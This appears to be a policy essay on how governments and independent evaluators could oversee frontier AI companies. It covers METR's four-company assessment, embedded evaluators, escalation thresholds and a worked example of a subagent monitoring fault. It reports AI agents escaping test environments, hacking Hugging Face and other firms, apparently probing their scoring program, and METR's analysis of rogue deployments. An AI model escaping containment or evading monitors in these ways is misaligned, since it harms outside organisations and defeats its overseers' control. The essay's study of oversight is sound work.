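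The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start. Still, models progressed from the easy network to the hardest one in less than eight months. Tests of one developer's models alone could not have shown this. An evaluator inside OpenAI would have learned that OpenAI's new models were better at hacking than its old ones, but not how they compared with rivals' models on the same network.

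The American government has gone further than the British in restricting models, but has told the public less about how it tests them. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. Tucker and colleagues cite the 18-day suspension as an example of executive discretion without a statutory process. According to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI then limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, and launched it publicly on 9 July.

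The White House announced the testing framework that summer but decided not to release it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. Patrick Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the new process were confidential.

The government has good reasons to keep its test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass tests it had seen in advance, and some questions would be dangerous in themselves. These reasons don't apply to the framework, so the government could publish which dangers it tests for, what result would lead it to restrict a model, and who decides. Without this information, a company cannot prepare, an embedded evaluator cannot check the same things earlier in development, and nobody outside government can tell whether the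 government treats two companies alike.

### The independence of the American centre

The government's testing experts work at CAISSI, a small centre in the Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director of the centre since then. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

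The same story reports that the White House recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear the administration might alter or mute findings the AI industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention, and perhaps more money.

The evidence for the new arrangement is thin. It comes from two anonymous former officials, and nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. Supporters are also right that a testing office is not much use if nobody senior listens to it. But the arrangement weakens the argument that a central body is safer from capture than an evaluator inside a company. CAISSI may depend less than METR on any one company's goodwill, but it depends far more on the president's. An administration that wants American companies to win a race with China could pressure its testers even if no company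 asked it to.

Publication would partly guard against political pressure. When METR disagreed with Anthropic over its early-warning threshold, anyone could read both sides. If a White House office softened a CAISSI report not meant for publication, only a few insiders would know. The public could notice such pressure more easily if the law required the centre to publish its main conclusions by a fixed date and to state whether anyone outside it had asked for changes.

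### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 is the best example so far of a synthesis that uses information from inside several companies. The companies shared their most capable internal models and the models' unedited written reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what it could disclose, and wrote one public report on all four.

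METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

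The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published less than two weeks before METR began its assessment, gives a more reassuring impression. It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The two judgments are compatible, because by "loss of control" Bengio's team meant a situation with no clear way to regain control, which is much worse than a small rogue deployment. But METR had newer models and unpublished information. Officials who had read only the international report would have been less prepared for what happened in July.

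METR discloses the concessions it made to get this access. Any company could withdraw without METR announcing it, up until the company approved the release of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment.

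METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capability or safety. This is understandable for an evaluator that depends on the companies' cooperation, but comparison is a large part of what a central body can offer. A regulator would not have learned from the public report which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring. A compromise used in aviation might work here, in which each company privately receives a comparison of its own results with the average. With only four companies, however, each could guess a good deal about the others.

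Even without a ranking, the exercise gave the public a conclusion about the industry as a whole, which four separate reports might not have done. The companies had no right to approve the public report, so none of them could block that conclusion. METR tentatively planned to run a similar exercise in late 2026. If the method stays the same, the second report could show whether the danger has grown as METR expected.

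### The incidents of summer 2026

The strongest evidence for combining reports on AI companies comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed security incidents from internal testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. By mid-August the public knew that Anthropic's agents had also reached the internet from a supposedly secure internal environment and hacked into other companies, as Hiscott and colleagues reported.

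The timing of OpenAI's discoveries suggests that the attack on Hugging Face prompted a search that turned up older incidents, though the company may have had other reasons to look. The breach of the Australian Medicare portal came before that attack, but it first appears in OpenAI's records in August, during a review of past runs. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

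If OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic or Meta to search, it warned them about a danger that one company had already encountered, a warning nobody gave TWA's pilots in 1974. The findings of such a search are still real, because the agents had already got out before it began. But the way these searches start affects any estimate of how common such incidents are, since a company that never searched has nothing to disclose and may look safer than one that did.

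An official who had only the report on Hugging Face could have blamed a badly built test environment at OpenAI. That explanation became much less convincing when agents from Anthropic, which had trained its own models and built its own controls, got out as well. Charnock and colleagues attribute both companies' incidents to weaknesses in how they monitored and contained their agents, which no outsider had yet examined in depth. If several developers share these weaknesses, it makes sense to set a common standard for test environments rather than repair only one company's.

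The comparison does not show that the agents had the same goal. On-site investigators at OpenAI concluded that the models were trying to understand the program that scored them. Investigators would need to examine the records at Anthropic and Meta in similar detail to learn whether the agents there had the same goal. If they did, better containment would not fix the underlying problem, and developers would also need to change how they train and score their models.

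A nonprofit's newsletter compared two of the companies' accounts within weeks of their publication, without a new government office and while the next annual reports were still months away. The case therefore supports combining reports more than it supports any particular central body. But the newsletter's writers could use only what companies had chosen to disclose. A government with the power to demand answers could have asked every other developer whether it had searched its own records, how far back it had searched, and what it had found.

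## Ways to join local observers to a central body

A central office that asks every AI company the same question needs someone on site who can check the answers. The United States has begun to get people on site, but little connects them to the government. Under the White House accord, a committee of each company's own board evaluates the external auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

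Voluntary access can also shrink. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November but argues that these agreements do not meet the pledge.

### Five proposals

The table compares five ways to connect observers to a government more firmly.

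| Proposal | Who employs the observers? | What may they see? | What must they pass on? | Who can act? | Who checks the observers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervision | The government | Documents, staff, internal meetings | Whatever they judge important | The supervisors | Mainly the law that limits their remit |
| Dedicated continuous supervision | The government, probably using fees from the industry | The same, plus a constant flow of data | Whatever they judge important | The supervisors | Newly rotated colleagues and other agencies |
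| Embedded third parties | Independent groups such as METR | Logs, staff messages, executives | Answers to officials' questions, and urgent dangers | Officials | The government |
| Filings and examinations | The government, later also accredited private firms | Models, safety practices, company records | Any imminent severe danger that existing rules miss | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | Second examiners and the Government Accountability Office |
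| Joint inspection | The American and Chinese governments | Messages, code, work logs, computing records | Breaches of an agreed limit | Probably the two governments | Not settled |

### Supervisors who work for the government

Under Wills's proposal, supervisors would at first mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a developer's licence. They would also learn about new capabilities before the public did.

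Officials with this much discretion may use it arbitrarily, and a company may not know in advance what will satisfy them. Wills replies that discretion also lets officials respond mildly, such as with informal advice, where a rigid rule would require a penalty, and that rigid rules can soon be out of date. The law could also confine supervisors to the most serious risks, so that they don't gradually take on every complaint about AI. This is a good case for discretion over what to investigate, but a weaker one for discretion to revoke a licence, which should require written reasons and carry a right of appeal.

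Some supporters of supervision also want it to be *dedicated*, with each team following only one company, and *continuous*, with frequent data and routine conversations all year and occasional deeper examinations. This is expensive, but only a handful of American companies would need it. The team could be based outside the company. Nuclear inspectors have to look at pumps and valves, but bank supervisors can do nearly everything remotely, and British ones usually do. On this view, AI is more like banking, and supervisors would need to be on site mainly when they examined the inside of a model, so that no copy of its weights left the building.

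Staff can keep things from a remote team by discussing them in person, and the team depends on the company to select and organise most of what it reads. Supporters of remote oversight answer that every other kind of regulator has the same problem with fewer powers, and that a company caught hiding something can expect a much longer investigation. Both points are fair, but they do not show that observers can do without a presence on site. The studies of office closures found that banks took more risk after their supervisors moved away, even though the supervisors kept their legal powers. A sensible compromise would be to do the routine reading remotely and keep one or two people in the building.

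### Private evaluators with a line to officials

Another proposal would place evaluators from nonprofits such as METR, rather than government officials, in the companies' offices. The evaluators would read internal messages and investigate incidents, but they could not order the company to do anything. Each team would know which official to call if it saw something dangerous. This could begin without a new law, because the White House could tell companies that it expected them to admit evaluators.

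Its supporters give four reasons for preferring private evaluators:

- The government does not have enough people who can do the work.
- Several departments are competing to run AI policy, so expertise built up in one of them could go to waste if another won.
- Engineers already know the evaluators and would say less in front of an official.
- Government officials in the daily business of private companies would resemble the Chinese Communist Party's practice, and a private body puts some distance between the state and the company.

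The first two reasons are convincing for the next year or two. The other two weaken as the link to the government becomes closer. If an evaluator searches a company's messages because the White House asked, the engineers will probably treat that evaluator as an official, and a court might too.

The usual objection is that hosts could capture the evaluators, who depend on their consent. Supporters reply that a government requirement would end that dependence and let evaluators be tougher. They concede that evaluators would still have friends among their hosts' staff, so the government would have to oversee the evaluators and would still need some experts of its own. But checking a few evaluation teams takes far fewer people than following the training of every frontier model.

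Officials must also trust the person who calls. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded work on AI risk. An administration that disliked the movement could ignore a correct warning. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions about AI development. Apollo wants evaluators to try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer, which would at least give a sceptical official something definite to check.

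### Filings, examinations and a 72-hour order

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), relies more on written rules. It would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Every quarter, they would tell the government confidentially how far they had automated their own research, including the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of that work's results that a person examines. If automation changed materially between filings, the company would have four business days to report it.

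Government examiners would test a company's models and inspect its safety practices. If they saw an imminent danger of severe harm that neither federal standards nor the company's own safety framework addressed, they would have to report it immediately. Senior officials could then order a halt to development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

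The plan needs many more skilled examiners than the American government has, and no part of it can work until Congress pays for them. ARI says Congress should provide dedicated money and special hiring powers, and that accredited private firms could take over some of the work later. In the final phase, two firms would examine each area of risk at each company. The company would choose one and the government the other, and a marked difference between their findings would lead to a review. The developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator. This design borrows the most promising parts of the Gujarat experiment.

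Like the form in the hurried alert reviews example, the filings could be truthful and still not reveal the problem. ARI would also make companies report whether reviewers' workloads allow a real assessment. That is the right question, but an examiner would have to watch the reviewers to know whether the company's answer was true.

### Inspectors from a rival country

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal. If the United States and China agreed to slow AI development, each would send inspectors into the other's leading companies. The inspectors could read staff messages, code, work logs and records of computing use, but could not change anything. They could also question staff and use AI agents to search the records. This access would let them check, for example, how long AI agents work without supervision or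 whether a data centre only runs finished models. The article compares this to the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads. It is less clear who would act on a violation, because the article sometimes describes the inspectors as enforcing the limits themselves.

Inspectors would learn valuable trade secrets. AI Frontiers replies that a determined state can steal these secrets anyway, by hacking a company or bribing its staff. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told a congressional committee that China lacks capital, talent and chips and so must increasingly compete by illegitimate means. This testimony supports the claim that theft is a serious threat, but it also weakens AI Frontiers' reply. If China still has to steal American secrets, it does not yet have all of them, and lawful access would help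 it get the rest. Exchanging inspectors makes sense only if both governments fear an uncontrolled race more than they value their secrets.

Either country could also hide a project from the inspectors. The proposed remedy is to compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing power that companies declare, and to check satellite images and electricity use. This would probably expose a large data centre but would be less reliable for a project that needed few chips.

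### One fault at three companies

A worked example shows how much the link between observers and the centre matters. It resembles a real case. During the March pilot at Anthropic, METR found a bug that left some calls to subagents (agents that other agents start) unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, according to Charnock and colleagues. Suppose a similar fault appears at three companies, A, B and C, under these assumptions:

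- Each company runs its own modified copy of the same free monitoring program, so a repair at one does not reach the others.
- All three install an update on day 0. There is a 1 percent chance that it hides subagents from the monitor.
- The evaluators notice an unexplained gap in the logs on day 1 at A, day 3 at B and day 6 at C. As in the earlier example of fusion, each gap is four times as likely if the program is faulty, so one gap means a 4 percent chance of a fault and three mean 39 percent.
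- Confidentiality agreements forbid the evaluators to talk to each other.
- To check the program, a company has to stop its agents for two days. It can then repair any fault at once.
- A company that gets no warning finds and repairs the fault on day 30.
- A central office takes a day to compare reports, and evaluators take a day to answer its questions.

**Observers who may act alone.** A's evaluator, who happens to be cautious, sees the gap on day 1 and stops the agents. By day 3, A has found and repaired the fault. B's evaluator notices a gap on day 3 but knows nothing about A, and accepts an engineer's guess that a disk was full. C's evaluator does much the same on day 6. B and C run the faulty program until day 30.

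If all three evaluators were as cautious as A's, the last repair would come on day 8. But suppose a sound program also produces a gap at 10 percent of companies. Over 100 updates, evaluators who stopped the agents at every gap would do so about 30 times for a sound program and about once for a faulty one, and the companies would soon lose patience. The power to stop the agents is also easy to abuse. An evaluator who thinks AI is advancing too fast could use any odd log entry to stop the work, and a captured evaluator could ignore the same entry without anyone outside knowing.

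**A centre that receives only standard reports** The office gets a quarterly form from each company and a report of any incident that meets a legal definition. A gap in a log has hurt nobody, so no company has to report it. The evaluators' notes stay on site. By day 30 the companies have found the fault themselves, but on the quarterly form they may state only that the monitor covered 99 percent of agent activity.

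Requiring companies to report unexplained gaps within 72 hours would help a lot. The last report would arrive on day 9, and the office could order a check on day 10. But the office would first have to notice that the reports matched, and one company might file the gap under "storage", another under "monitoring" and the third under "software updates". Companies could also abuse this design in less noticeable ways, by looking less hard for gaps or describing them as routine.

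**Observers who may pause and must notify.** On day 1, A's evaluator tells the central office about the gap but does not stop the agents, because nothing suggests immediate danger. On day 2, the office asks the evaluators at B and C whether they have seen anything unusual since the update. Both search the logs and find gaps on day 3. On day 4, the office tells all three evaluators that the chance of a fault is now 39 percent, and the evaluators order a pause of up to 72 hours. The companies find the fault and repair it on day 6.

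The table adds up the days on which each company ran the faulty program with its agents at work.

| Design | First stop | Last repair | Days with faulty monitoring (three companies combined) | Chance of a fault at each stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers act alone, and only A's does | Day 1 | Day 30 | 61 | 4% |
| Observers act alone, and all three do | Day 1 | Day 8 | 10 | 4% |
| Quarterly reports | None before day 30 | Day 30 | 90 | – |
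| Reports within 72 hours | Day 10 | Day 12 | 30 | 39% |
| Observers notify the centre and may pause | Day 4 | Day 6 | 12 | 39% |

The last design is slower at A than a cautious evaluator acting alone. If A's evaluator had seen an agent trying to break out, three days would have been far too long, and the evaluator should have paused the agents before notifying the office. The design will also often be wrong, because even with three gaps the program is more likely to be sound than faulty. When the program is sound, all three companies lose two days of work needlessly.

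The office could reduce that loss by asking only A to stop and check the program while B and C carried on, an option that an evaluator who sees only one company could not consider. This would save four company-days of work but, if there was a fault, add four days of faulty monitoring. With a 39 percent chance of a fault, stopping all three is worthwhile only if a day of faulty monitoring does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a day's pause.

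The example favours the centre because all three companies found gaps. If a faulty program leaves a gap at 40 percent of companies, it would leave one at all three only about one time in sixteen, so a rule that always required three gaps would miss most faults. If B and C had found nothing, the chance of a fault would have fallen below 2 percent, and A's evaluator would have had good reason to suspect the disk.

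This design has its own opportunities for abuse. An evaluator could order one 72-hour pause after another, and a company could invent a gap to get its rivals stopped. Officials who wanted to punish a company could encourage its evaluator to find a problem. The office should therefore see part of the log before it recommends a wider pause, and nobody should be able to order a second pause on the same evidence.

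### When to tell, when to pause and when to prohibit

Charnock and colleagues say that what should trigger escalation is an important question, but do not try to answer it. The example suggests a low threshold for telling the centre, a higher one for a pause and the highest for a prohibition. An evaluator cannot calculate whether a fault has a 4 or a 14 percent chance of being real, so the thresholds should be based on things people can observe. For instance, a rule could require evaluators to report any gap in monitoring that the company cannot explain within a day.

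Evaluators should report some faults to a central office even after the company has fixed them. Anthropic quickly fixed its subagent bug, but other developers might have had the same one. If evaluators escalate only unresolved concerns, the central office will hear least about faults at the companies that fix them fastest, and won't know to ask slower companies about the same faults.

A pause delays a company by a few days, while a ban can cost it billions, so observers could have the power to pause an activity, but only officials who have heard both sides should be able to prohibit it. ARI would reserve even the 72-hour order for senior officials. That guards against reckless examiners, but it requires an official to be reachable on nights and weekends. A better rule would let observers pause one narrow activity, such as agents starting other agents, and leave wider orders to the officials.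 Dessein's result suggests that a veto makes subordinates timid, so a reversal should not count against an observer who followed the agreed threshold.

ARI would reduce the need for emergency orders by requiring each company to set its own conditions for stopping work in its safety framework. If the company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, work would stop until they resolved the disagreement. This would give the company a strong reason to settle quickly, but it would also let a hostile regulator stop a company simply by continuing to disagree. A deadline for the regulator's decision would fix most of this problem.

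### A channel the company cannot edit

None of these thresholds matters if the company can rewrite the warning. One option Charnock and colleagues discuss is a largely unredacted report to a government body, under conditions the evaluators and the company agree on beforehand. They would reserve this for serious cases in which the company's own governance has failed. In the three-company example, waiting for such a failure would be too late, because A's governance did not fail. A's managers had no reason to think the gap was serious until somebody asked B and C.

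The everyday channel should therefore allow short, tentative messages. The company could get a copy and send its own comments, but it should not be able to change or withhold the message. It could still redact trade secrets from anything the evaluators published. Charnock and colleagues also want individual evaluators to be protected if they report a serious danger to the authorities, in case their own organisation prefers to keep quiet.

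Such a channel may lead a company to refuse to host evaluators, which is the best argument for making access a legal requirement. Staff may also talk less freely or, as Charnock and colleagues warn, move sensitive discussions to places that evaluators cannot see. It would help if evaluators reported on conditions rather than individuals. For example, the office needs to know that reviewers close alerts too quickly, but not which employees talked about it.

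### Questions from the centre, and the secrets they reveal

In the example, the office's question on day 2 did more good than the comparison that followed it. Without the question, C's evaluator would not have noticed the gap until day 6, the pause would have started on day 7, and the companies would have had a combined 21 days of faulty monitoring instead of 12. Most proposals focus much more on what observers send to the centre than on what the centre sends back. The analysts in Nawa got a new list of questions every night, and evaluators at AI companies could get one every week.

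The wording of these questions can bias the answers. If the office asks whether the update has caused gaps in the subagent logs, evaluators may see gaps that aren't there. "Has anything unusual happened since the update?" is less leading and reveals less about the company that raised the concern. The office should also insist that every evaluator answer, because a clear "no" is evidence against a fault, while silence may mean only that the evaluator was busy.

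A central office that pools reports becomes an attractive target for hackers, a danger Wills raises about supervisors in general. The simplest protection is to collect less. To compare the three companies, the office needed to know only which program each company used, when the company installed the update and whether a gap followed. The full logs could stay where they were, and an official who needed to see more could visit.

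Companies will also want limits on how officials use what they learn. ARI would exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and never penalise a developer solely for a truthful disclosure. It would publish summaries only of the filings on safety, evaluation and oversight, which are less commercially sensitive. The office could use the same distinction to decide what to pass on to other companies. Details of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help a competitor, so very few people should see them. A warning that a free program hides some agents reveals almost nothing sensitive, so every company that uses the program should get it the same day.
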